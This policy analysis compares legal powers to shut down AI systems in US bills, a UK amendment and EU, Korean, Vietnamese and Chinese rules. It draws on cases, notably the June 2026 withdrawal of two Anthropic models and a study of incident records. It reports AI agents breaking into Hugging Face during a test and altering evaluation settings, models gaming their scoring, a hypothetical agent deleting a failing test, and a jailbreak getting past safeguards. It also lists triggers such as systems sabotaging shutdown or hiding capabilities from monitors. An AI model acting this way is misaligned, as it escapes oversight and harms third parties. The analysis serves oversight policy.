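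Before they began training, developers would have needed the capability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", though the bill set no time limit. When using this capability, they would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This caveat was sensible but left the decision to the developer. A developer whose model helped to run a power grid could have cited it to delay a shutdown.

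SB 1047 would also have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written policies for shutting down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, once that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest cluster the bill covered could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so at full capacity it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The clause was carelessly drafted, because it required a "full shutdown" of resources, while the bill's definition of that term covers only models and their training. But the clause would have given a second company the means to stop a model if its developer could not or would not do so.

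From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, including its ability to shut down its models. The main penalty would have been a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that lacked a working shutdown capability without causing such harm or threat would have risked a court order but not this fine.

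Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report serious safety incidents but omit SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Either state could therefore learn that a developer had lost control of a model and have no assurance that anyone could stop it.

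### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would bring back the duty to be able to shut a model down and add a power to order a shutdown.

The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

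The revenue test could exempt the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if revenue is counted separately for each model, the bill would not cover it until January 2028 at the earliest. Counting revenue from all of a company's covered models makes more sense. The Department of Homeland Security could specify which method applies when it updates both definitions by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

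The capability duty would also come from a departmental rule, due within the same 90 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
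4. shut the technology down.

Terminating users' access leaves the developer's own agents running, but stopping inference halts them too. Suspending one account is the narrowest measure and probably the one a company would use most.

The Secretary must also consider a graduated set of measures for the rule: slowing the model or limiting its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending the model, and shutting it down. The set also includes moving a dependent operation to a backup or an earlier version of the model, so that a hospital, for example, could fall back on last year's version. The Secretary only has to consider these measures, so the final rule could omit them.

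CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model within 180 days. Companies might therefore have to build the capability three months before CISA published those standards.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

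- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

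The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. The bill lists serious examples, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the list is not exhaustive. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which on a literal reading would be enough for an order. However, the order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a deleted test.

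The damage trigger has the opposite problem, because it comes too late. It would not yet apply to a malfunctioning system that had killed nine people and was still running. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" and quotes a supporter who refers to a "credible risk" of such harm. But under the bill, an order requires an incident that has already happened, and a credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider.

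The best-drafted part of the bill covers what happens after an order. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users where it can, and confirm its compliance to the Secretary. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The EU AI Act has no equivalent.

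The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order has no expiry date.

A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the covered technology, so even the lower of the bill's two maximum fines, $2 million a day, could exceed that revenue. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must hold a hearing and weigh factors such as the company's culpability and good faith.

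### Gaps in the drafting

The bill never defines "shut down". Because it lists shutting down separately from stopping inference and terminating access, a court would probably look for an additional meaning. It could mean that training ends too, as in SB 1047, or that the company removes the model from its servers. It almost certainly doesn't mean deletion, because the company has to preserve the weights. If a company stopped inference but continued a training run, two inspectors could disagree about whether it had complied.

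The bill also sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. "As soon as practicable" applies only to preserving the data, notifying users and confirming the result. The rule could add a deadline, and presumably an order could too.

The bill doesn't require shutdown drills either. CISA must verify compliance after an order, but it has no duty to watch a company test its switch beforehand. It could use its investigative powers to demand any test results the company has. EU trading firms, by contrast, must stress-test their kill functions every year.

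The lack of a drill matters more because of the bill's 30-day cure. A minor violation, or a technical defect that results in a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The cure applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown and the company finds that a software update has broken its switch. The company could take 29 days to repair this technical defect and owe nothing, although defying an order for that long could otherwise cost $580 million, at $20 million a day. A drafter could keep the cure for defects that a company finds in its own drills and exclude any defect that first appears during an emergency.

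A developer that uses its model only in-house falls outside the bill, because it does not offer the model to third parties. It is less clear whether the bill reaches the in-house model of a developer that sells one model and uses a stronger one only in-house. The rule must cover "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include the stronger model once selling the other one brings the company under the bill.

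### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers on 19 July and changed the evaluation's settings.

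Lieu's office cites the incident as a reason for the bill, yet the Secretary might have had no power to act on it, because a covered incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and this one happened during a structured test. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had reached another company's computers. But the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would have a reasonable case. The bill could avoid this dispute by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

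If the Secretary won that argument, the incident would count as a loss of control, since OpenAI did not intend an attack on Hugging Face. The order would still need careful wording, because stopping inference for the test alone would have halted the agents, while terminating users' access would have left them running and cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test. The government might also have learned of the incident too late, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

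SB 1047's shutdown requirement fits these facts better. Developers had to be able to shut down every model they controlled, whether or not customers could use it, with no exception for tests. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day in July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). Most of it concerns transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents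 an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let the government act before any incident occurs, and it covers models that a developer uses only in-house.

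The word "imminent" limits the power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so any model that now poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe might qualify. A drafter who wanted to confine the power to emergencies would require the harm itself to be imminent.

The safeguards are stronger than those in the AI Kill Switch Act. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then go to court. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

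The summary does not include a duty to build a way to shut a model down. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers incident response, but they could do so without testing a shutdown. The Secretary might then order a stop that nobody could carry out, as could happen under Korea's law.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own order power. An order from Homeland Security after a loss of control might rest on much the same facts, and the developer could challenge it as a way around that limit.

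The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets. States might still be able to require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, because that duty is in none of those areas. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

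### The British proposal to shut down data centres

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would allow regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that the data centre makes available. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal and that more than ten MPs from several parties support it.

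The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that it poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe began, but only after the compromise had begun. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. A company whose systems the government had turned off could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

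The clause contains several provisions that the American bills lack. Regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure channels for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. An inspector could ask for the date and result of the last exercise. Breaking these regulations would be a crime.

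Its main gap is models that are not yet in public use. An AI system counts only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, have access to it. If a model escaped during training and attacked a hospital network, the minister could not use the power, even to close the data centre where it was being trained. The clause mentions systems that "escape human oversight", including "superintelligent AI", only as a topic for the government's six-monthly reports.

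The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government opposed the idea in September. In a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a Cabinet Office spokesperson says that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The BBC judged that the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. The government also declined to support a separate bill by Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent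 AI* (2026).

On 19 October, ministers instead tabled an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

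An earlier government amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), comes closer to a shutdown power. It would let a minister direct providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if its use creates a risk to national security. The supplier can be abroad, so a minister could tell a power company to disconnect an American AI model, though the model would keep running for everyone else. Each direction would have to set a reasonable period for compliance, so an inspector would have a date to check.

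The bill was nearing the end of its passage in late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on the 24th, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

| Proposal | What would have to stop | When | Speed and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them | On conditions the developer sets in advance | "Promptly"; annual audit |
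| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, user access, a single account or the whole technology | After a covered incident | No time limit or drill; verification after an order |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | No capability duty in the summary |
| Sobel's clause | A data centre, or AI systems it makes available | When a compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Regular exercises |

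### A model that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. Suppose a university in Leeds runs a copy for 20,000 students, a bank in New York runs one on its own servers, and a gang of fraudsters runs one on rented computers abroad. If the developer then discovers that the model helps people attack hospital networks, it can take down its own service and the download page, but all three copies will keep working.

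SB 1047 explicitly incorporated this limit by confining a full shutdown to copies under the developer's control. For other copies, it relied on prevention by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its duty on computing clusters might also have reached the fraudsters, but only if they rented from a company subject to California law and used enough computing power to train a frontier model, which is far more than running a copy normally takes.

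The AI Kill Switch Act is ambiguous about which copies of a model a company must be able to shut down. If "shut down such technology" includes every copy, a company that publishes weights can never comply, and the law would in effect ban publishing weights for companies above the thresholds. If the phrase covers only the company's own service, the three copies are lawful and nobody has to be able to stop them. A developer that only publishes weights may not be covered, since a download is not obviously "similar" to a hosted service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, so the answer could change from one year to the next. Congress would do better to choose one reading itself.

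Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model includes making it available for copying. An order could therefore stop further downloads from the developer, but not the use of copies that people already have.

Sobel's clause would apply to the copy in Leeds if it ran in a data centre that the bill regulates and 20,000 students count as a "substantial number". The minister would not need the developer's cooperation, but could not reach the bank or the fraudsters. Once the weights are public, a government can stop only the copies it can find on computers within its jurisdiction, so any control over the others has to come before publication.

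### Reasons for a shutdown law, and objections

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no American law guarantees that a developer can shut down a malfunctioning model. Lieu's office points out that the government had to use an export law in June to restrict two Anthropic models. Lieu adds that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions. His office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence of support for the principle, but probably few of those voters had a view on the 30-day cure period.

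Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers that can shut down their agents will win customers from those that can't. He compares the capability to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. If he is right, developers can be expected to build it without a law. The better argument for a legal requirement is that customers cannot see whether a shutdown works, so they may not reward a company that has tested one.

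Supporters of the FRONTIER Act emphasize uniform rules more. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents it as a single national standard, and co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that it applies to only a handful of companies.

Sobel argued on sovereignty grounds in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) that Britain is helpless in an AI emergency because the government cannot "pull the plug" on the country's own data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the BBC that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. He is probably right about that danger, and the Cabinet Office's objection is similar. But both objections are weak against a narrower use of the power, such as turning off an AI system in a London data centre that is attacking British hospitals. That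 would help regardless of what other countries are building.

A shutdown law also concentrates power. An official who can turn off a model used by millions of people could use that power to punish a company or silence a service before an election. The AI Kill Switch Act is vulnerable to this abuse because its loss-of-control trigger is broad and its orders never expire. Its supporters can point to the court review and the required report to Congress after every order. They can also reply that the government has already restricted models under the export law, which was not written for this purpose. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and burden of proof are more convincing safeguards, and Congress could add them to the AI Kill Switch Act without weakening its capability duty.

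A shutdown mechanism may also attract attackers. In the Commons debate on Sobel's clause, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Someone could have used them to disable whole transport networks. The comparison is imperfect, because operators would know about a legally required switch and could guard it, and developers can already cut off the models they host. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would also carry out the shutdown itself, so hackers who broke into a government network could not shut down a model directly, though they could still send the company a forged order. Sobel's clause addresses this risk by requiring secure channels, while the American bill does not require a company to check that an order is genuine.

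The objection about disruption is the hardest to answer. Closing a data centre turns off everything inside it, which may include a hospital's records as well as the dangerous AI system. Sobel's clause lets the minister target the AI system alone but does not require the minister to try that first. The AI Kill Switch Act is better because it requires proportionate orders and raises the option of a backup. But a backup that is an earlier version of the same model may share the defect that prompted the order, and any backup is of little use if the hospital has never tried running on it. Both American bills put their duties on developers, and neither requires the hospitals and power companies that depend on a model to prepare for losing it.

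## Who may order a stop, on what grounds and for how long

The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China have already enacted rules that let officials stop an AI system and rules that require firms to do so without waiting for an order. Either kind of rule needs an authority (who may stop the system), a trigger (the event or evidence that permits or compels the stop) and a duration (how long the stop lasts and what ends it). Suppose a law lets a health minister suspend a hospital's diagnostic tool after a patient dies, but sets no duration. If the maker fixes the fault within a week, the hospital still won't know whether it may turn the tool back on.

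### Powers and duties already enacted

The table lists the main provisions, whose texts Perez reproduces.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Deadline | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 20 | Provider | It considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaches the Act | Immediately | The system, if the provider withdraws, disables or recalls it instead of repairing it |
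| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to consider that use under the instructions may present a risk | "Without undue delay" for the notice; none stated for the suspension | The deployer's own use |
| EU AI Act, Art. 79 | National authority | It finds that a system it suspected of presenting a risk breaches the Act | At most 15 working days for the firm to act | The system's sale, or its use after a recall |
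| EU AI Act, Art. 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Without undue delay | Whatever has to stop to remove the risk |
| EU AI Act, Art. 83 | National authority | A formal fault persists, such as missing documentation | Without delay | The system's sale, or its use after a recall |
| EU AI Act, Art. 93 | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | None | A general-purpose model's availability |
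| Korea, Informatization Act, Art. 60 | Head of any central agency | A shutdown is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body | None | The technology and the services it provides |
| Vietnam, AI law, Art. 12 | Developer and provider; state agency | A serious incident | "Promptly" for firms; none for the agency | The system |
| China, 2023 measures, Arts. 14 and 21 | Provider; regulator | The provider discovers illegal content; it refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | "Promptly" for the provider; none for the regulator | The content; the service |
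| China, 2026 measures, Arts. 24 and 30 | Provider; regulator | The provider discovers a major security threat; it refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | None | The service |

The only number in the table is the EU's 15 working days, and none of these provisions sets an end date for a stop. Vietnam's law calls its suspension temporary but does not specify its length.

### How the EU's powers work

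National authorities in the EU must take several steps before they can stop a system themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. The article sets no time limit for this evaluation. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and it may set a deadline shorter than 15 working days. The authority may ban, withdraw or recall the system on its national market only if the firm fails to act.

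These measures are provisional at first. They count as justified if neither another national authority nor the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices the Act prohibits. The authority has to tell the others how long its measure will last, but the article sets no maximum. An order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse unless the Secretary renewed it.

Article 82 is unusual because it applies even to systems that comply with every requirement. Article 83 has the clearest trigger, since an inspector can see whether a document is missing, but also the one least connected to danger.

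Articles 79, 82 and 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles 20 and 26 are among the high-risk rules that the July amendment postponed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists the kinds of breach that an authority can report to its counterparts: failures to meet the high-risk requirements, shortcomings in technical standards, prohibited practices, and breaches of the transparency duties in Article 50. Until the high-risk rules apply, authorities will have little to find beyond prohibited practices and transparency breaches.

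The amendment also moved some of this power to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office now has sole authority over providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as regulated products. It has the same authority over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. If a national regulator suspects that a model developer's own chatbot breaks the Act, it can ask the Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will. That is too slow for an emergency, although the Office can also act on its own initiative.

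Article 93 gives the Commission its power over the models themselves. The Commission "may request" action, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article attaches no such condition to withdrawing or recalling the model, even though that is more drastic. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do about copies that customers run themselves.

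Providers have some procedural protection. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests anything, and a recital reproduced on the EU law site Springlex gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance regulation. These include the right to be told the grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to be heard before it is taken.

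### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Article 60 grants very wide authority, but only when someone's life or body is in imminent danger. An agent that was emptying people's bank accounts would not meet that condition. A firm that receives a demand must comply unless it has "good cause". A separate Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT order a firm to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation.

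Perez believes Vietnam's law assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, deployers and users must record and report the incident, and a state agency can require a suspension or recall when necessary. During a transition period, Article 35 also lets the agency suspend or terminate older systems that it considers a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This period ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. After that, the agency can intervene only once a serious incident has occurred.

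China's rules mainly control information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it and to correct the model, for example by further training. The 2026 measures on human-like chatbots, which took effect on 15 July, require providers to plan for the end of a service and to notify users before it closes. Fines under the 2026 measures run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers, which is too little to deter a large company.

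### When a firm judges its own trigger

Several of these provisions require a firm to decide whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger.

Under Article 26(5), an employer that uses recruitment software must suspend its use if the employer has reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may create a risk. The provider wrote those instructions, and the employer usually has no independent way to examine the model. Read literally, the duty to suspend does not apply if the risk arises because the employer ignored the instructions, although the employer has then broken its separate duty to follow them.

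The words "reason to consider" do give an inspector something to examine. If a recruiter emailed her manager on Monday that the software was rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, the employer had a reason on Monday, whatever it concluded later. China's wording is weaker because it depends on what the provider "discovers", so a provider that never looks for security threats may never have to stop. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models leaves even more to the firm, because signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable but decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

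Perez finds only two risk triggers that do not depend on the regulated firm's judgment: Korea's Article 60 and Vietnam's transitional power. Article 82 of the AI Act is arguably a third. It applies when the authority has found no breach, although Perez groups it with triggers that presuppose one.

Even when an authority makes the decision, it depends on firms for evidence. A deployer must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authority. Perez proposes that the deployer report to both at once. If the deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. The deployer would still make the first judgment, but the provider could no longer shape the account before it reached the authority.

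### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Perez cites an Axios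 report that the company had 90 minutes.

This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm warned that such an order can also affect companies whose software sends requests to the model automatically, because a foreign employee may be using the model without knowing it.

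The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected to the grounds and the procedure. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that nobody had shown any harm from it, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company said that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair,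 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and outsiders cannot compare the account with the government's evidence because the directive is unpublished. Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with other models, which anyone with the Amazon prompts could check.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

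### What a stop statute would have had to settle

The government relied on export law because an executive order from earlier in June recognised the risks of frontier models but gave no official the power to halt one. That month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest, at the government's request but without a binding order. A statute would first have had to name the official who decides.

A statute would also have had to define how serious a jailbreak must be before an official may withdraw a model. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability. The statute could require a high score on that criterion, but the official would need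 independent tests, since Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The scope of the order caused the most disruption. If officials had asked Anthropic which users or requests it could restrict separately, they would have learned that it could not sort users by nationality but could already divert cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. An order to divert more of those requests until the new classifier was ready might have met the concern without cutting off everyone. A statute could require officials to consult the developer in this way before issuing an order, except in emergencies.

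Finally, Anthropic had no published end date to plan for or stated test to pass. The condition for its return emerged from two weeks of work with officials. A company with a worse relationship with the government might have waited much longer.

### How often a missing power matters

Perez's incident study gives some idea of how many cases a better power to order a stop could affect. Perez took a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database with 1,480 incidents and used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

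In 972 incidents, about 80 percent of the total, the system was not stopped. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it but did not. A new legal power would matter most in the 506 incidents where no one had the authority to stop it.

Among the 241 incidents with a stop, companies were responsible slightly more often than public bodies:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
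| An agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

These figures probably miss stops that prevented harm, because the database collects harms. The coding also records no stop when a system is withdrawn after the harm is complete, even for harms such as a car crash, which happens too fast for any regulator to interrupt, whatever its authority.

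The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance, and counted the remaining doubtful cases against the study's thesis. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and five needed correction.

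The split between authority and technology is the least secure result because it depends heavily on one coding rule, which classes deepfakes as legal gaps. Perez tests this by reclassifying the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which lowers the legal share from 80 percent to no lower than 68 percent. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and if all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would be 41 percent. That assumption is extreme, since a platform can remove a deepfake once someone has the power to demand it.

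Perez's finding that only seven of forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement needs a similar qualification. The survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving. In 2023, California used its vehicle rules to suspend the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company. An authority may therefore be able to stop an AI system in a regulated industry without any AI law.

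### Public orders or the firm's own decision

Firms can often act faster than any authority, which would first have to gather evidence and issue an order. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before it knew where the attack came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own test. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages.

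Firms also know their systems better, and stopping one without that knowledge can be deadly. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying pressure to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed forty-seven people.

The argument for a public power is that a firm may profit from a system that harms others. The seller of a biased sentencing tool loses revenue if courts stop using it, while its errors harm defendants. Leaving the decision to firms also keeps the reasons for it private. Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and did not disclose this until August.

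Public authorities can be slow as well. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and Europe on 12 March, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March.

Responsibility for stopping an AI system should be divided between firms and public authorities according to how quickly the harm occurs. A firm should have a duty to stop a system that is causing harm within minutes or hours, because nobody else can act in time. A public authority's power to order a stop is most useful against slower harm that the firm has reasons to tolerate. The legal gaps Perez identifies are concentrated in economic, societal and informational harms. Many of these continue for months, so an authority has time to hear the firm before it decides.

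### Wrongful and forged orders

A mistaken order can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. A court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the first court's ruling. Court review is weak protection if an agency can reissue its order. A statute could require findings about the particular AI system and forbid a second order on the same facts.

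The rule could also require the authority to consider milder measures than a stop. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company sent out a software update with new warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

Orders can also be forged, so a company that receives a letter telling it to cut off all its users has to check that the letter is genuine and that the sender has the power to order this. Korea's law makes this harder than necessary, because many officials can issue the demand and the Act does not define "central administrative agency". A statute could name one office, register an emergency contact at each firm, and require the firm to confirm every order by calling a number it already has. The deadline would run from that confirmation, so checking would not put the firm in breach. Perez adds that the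 check has to run independently of the AI system, since an agent that could judge stop commands might reject a valid one.

### Expiry, review and restart

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with a single order that had no end date. It lifted the order twenty months later, in November 2020, after specifying corrective work that each aircraft had to receive before it could fly again. An inspector could therefore check each aircraft individually.

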